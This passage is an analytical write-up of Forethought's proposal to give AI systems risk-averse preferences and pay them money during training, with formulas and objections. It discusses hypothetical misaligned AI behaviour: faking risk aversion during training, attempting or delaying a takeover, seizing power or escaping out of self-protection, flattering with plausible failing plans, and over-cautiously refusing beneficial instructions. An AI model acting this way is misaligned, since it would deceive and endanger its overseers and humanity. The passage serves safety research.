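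Risk aversion can be too strong, because an extremely averse agent cares almost entirely about the probability of getting something, however little. Forethought compares cooperating for a 51% chance of $394 with a 99% chance of stealing $10. At α = 0.01 the agent cooperates, but above about α = 0.072 it steals. Even at α = 0.01, it would steal if it could take more than about $70 with the same chance of success. The remedy is to make payment more reliable than theft, since raising the payment would barely help.

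Risk aversion can also be much weaker and still be useful. At α = 0.000001, the system is nearly risk-neutral about gambles for $1,000, and the payment in the main example rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this would still be affordable if the system's work were worth far more.

Exponential utility has no lower limit, which creates a different problem if the system cares about outcomes that can get very bad. Suppose it values blue paperclips, dislikes red ones, and applies the same utility function to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips then lowers expected utility by 4.85, and no number of blue paperclips could make up for that. If the system cared about human welfare in this way, it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even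 try to end humanity to prevent something worse. Forethought therefore advises against giving this risk attitude to a system that aims to maximize welfare, and prefers systems that follow instructions within set limits.

### Paying an AI system in training

One of Forethought's training methods would leave the reward unchanged and pay the system real money according to the reward it earned. The payments are set so that the utility of the money rises in a straight line with reward. Without discounting, and starting from no wealth, a total reward of R brings a total payment of

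−(1/α) · ln(1 − cR),

where c controls the size of the payments. With α = 0.01 and c = 0.1, total rewards of 1, 5 and 9 bring $10.54, $69.31 and $230.26. (Developers have to keep R below 10, where the payment becomes infinite.)

A policy that always earns a reward of 5 has the same mean reward as one that earns 1 or 9 with equal probability, so training on mean reward favors neither. In money, the first policy earns a sure $69 and the second earns $120 on average, so treating them as equal produces the intended risk aversion. The method reverses the argument from utility theory, because developers choose payments whose utility matches the reward instead of making the reward measure utility. A KL penalty can stay in place because the method changes neither the reward nor the penalty.

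Forethought proves that expected reward and expected utility rank every policy in the same order, but this doesn't show that the system will come to care about the money. A policy that ignored the payments would earn the same reward. The method also can't shape the system's attitude to risk if only two rewards are possible. Forethought notes that most training with automatic checks already includes length penalties or similar adjustments, which create more than two reward levels. For tasks that still have only two, it suggests letting the system bet on its own success.

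Other methods train directly on choices between gambles. These have shown that aversion learned at small stakes carries over only partly to enormous ones.

### Objections to the proposal

Some critics doubt that risk aversion would survive in a badly misaligned system, which might only pretend to be risk-averse during training. They also question why developers who could reliably control a system's attitude to astronomical gambles couldn't also control its goals. Forethought answers that risk aversion is a broader target, because many different goals would be acceptable if the system pursued them cautiously. Calculating the correct choice between two gambles is also easier than checking whether a long piece of work followed instructions. This is a reason to expect fewer errors in the reward, but it gives less assurance about a system that is deliberately hiding its preferences.

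Another objection is that a bolder system might be safer for humanity. A risk-neutral system may attempt a takeover that is likely to fail, and catching it would provide strong evidence of danger. A cautious system might accept payments until it became strong enough to win. Defenders of risk aversion respond that waiting for an attempt means accepting a real chance that it succeeds. They would instead give a risk-averse system money to spend freely and see whether its purchases revealed a hidden goal. Critics expect governments to take a failed takeover much more seriously than a strange purchase. That seems right, but the extra evidence would have to be worth the danger of obtaining it.

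The proposal also has to get honest work from AI systems on problems where people can't yet check the answers. If a system is paid when people accept its plan for aligning a more powerful successor, it can earn the money with a plausible plan that fails. Forethought would pay a basic wage for following instructions without suspicious behavior, plus a bonus once people could evaluate the work. The system would then have more reason to give honest advice than to flatter, as long as it expects people to survive and recognize good work later.

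Threats are harder to deal with. An adversary could threaten to destroy everything the system has unless it helped them, and a risk-averse system has a strong motive to avoid that loss. Defenders reply that developers can watch the system more closely than an adversary can and have a record of keeping their promises, so their own threat to stop paying is more credible. One critic answers that the system would then cooperate largely out of fear of its developers, who might also fail it through error or political change, and that escaping could become safer for it. At α = 0.01 the system cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars, so slow risks of this kind have little effect on it, though a system with a larger goal might assess them differently.

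A related worry is that a cautious system would seize power to protect itself. Forethought replies that a small payment can buy some protection, and that the system would prefer a good chance of softening a catastrophe to a smaller chance of preventing it. This holds only if modest sums are useful. If the only way to avoid the catastrophe were to win a war, a few hundred dollars would not help and the argument for cooperation would fail.

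A cautious system can still be useful to an employer who wants it to take risks. Forethought gives the example of hedge funds, which design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money will take more risks with the fund's. If R is the employer's profit, the payment formula above has the same effect on a cautious system, up to the cap.

### Keeping the inherited attitude

Developers could also leave the objective as it is, and the best reason to do so is that it is tractable. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy has a simple formula and doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward, and the penalty splits into a separate term for each token. The ordinary mean over chance events is also much easier to estimate than a strongly risk-sensitive criterion. So far, there is limited evidence that risk-averse fine-tuning reduces real harm, and a new criterion adds another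 setting that developers can get wrong.

These are good reasons to keep the form of the objective, but they don't support any particular value of β or show that neutrality toward chance is right for an agent that can lose someone's savings. Developers chose β to keep text fluent or to limit reward errors, and many have since set it to zero for reasons unrelated to risk.

A developer who uses a default risk attitude is still responsible for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness, such as knowingly driving with bad brakes, from negligence, such as never having the brakes checked. A company that deploys an agent without measuring which risks the agent takes resembles the negligent driver.

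The default is easiest to justify for text that people read before acting on it, where all the randomness is the model's own and a bad answer affects one person. For agents that act on their own, developers can keep the KL penalty on the model's choices and handle chance events outside the model separately. They can record the size of a harm in the reward instead of scoring every failure as 0, or apply a risk-averse criterion only to irreversible outcomes. Both changes require someone to judge how bad the outcomes are, which developers cannot do by tuning β.
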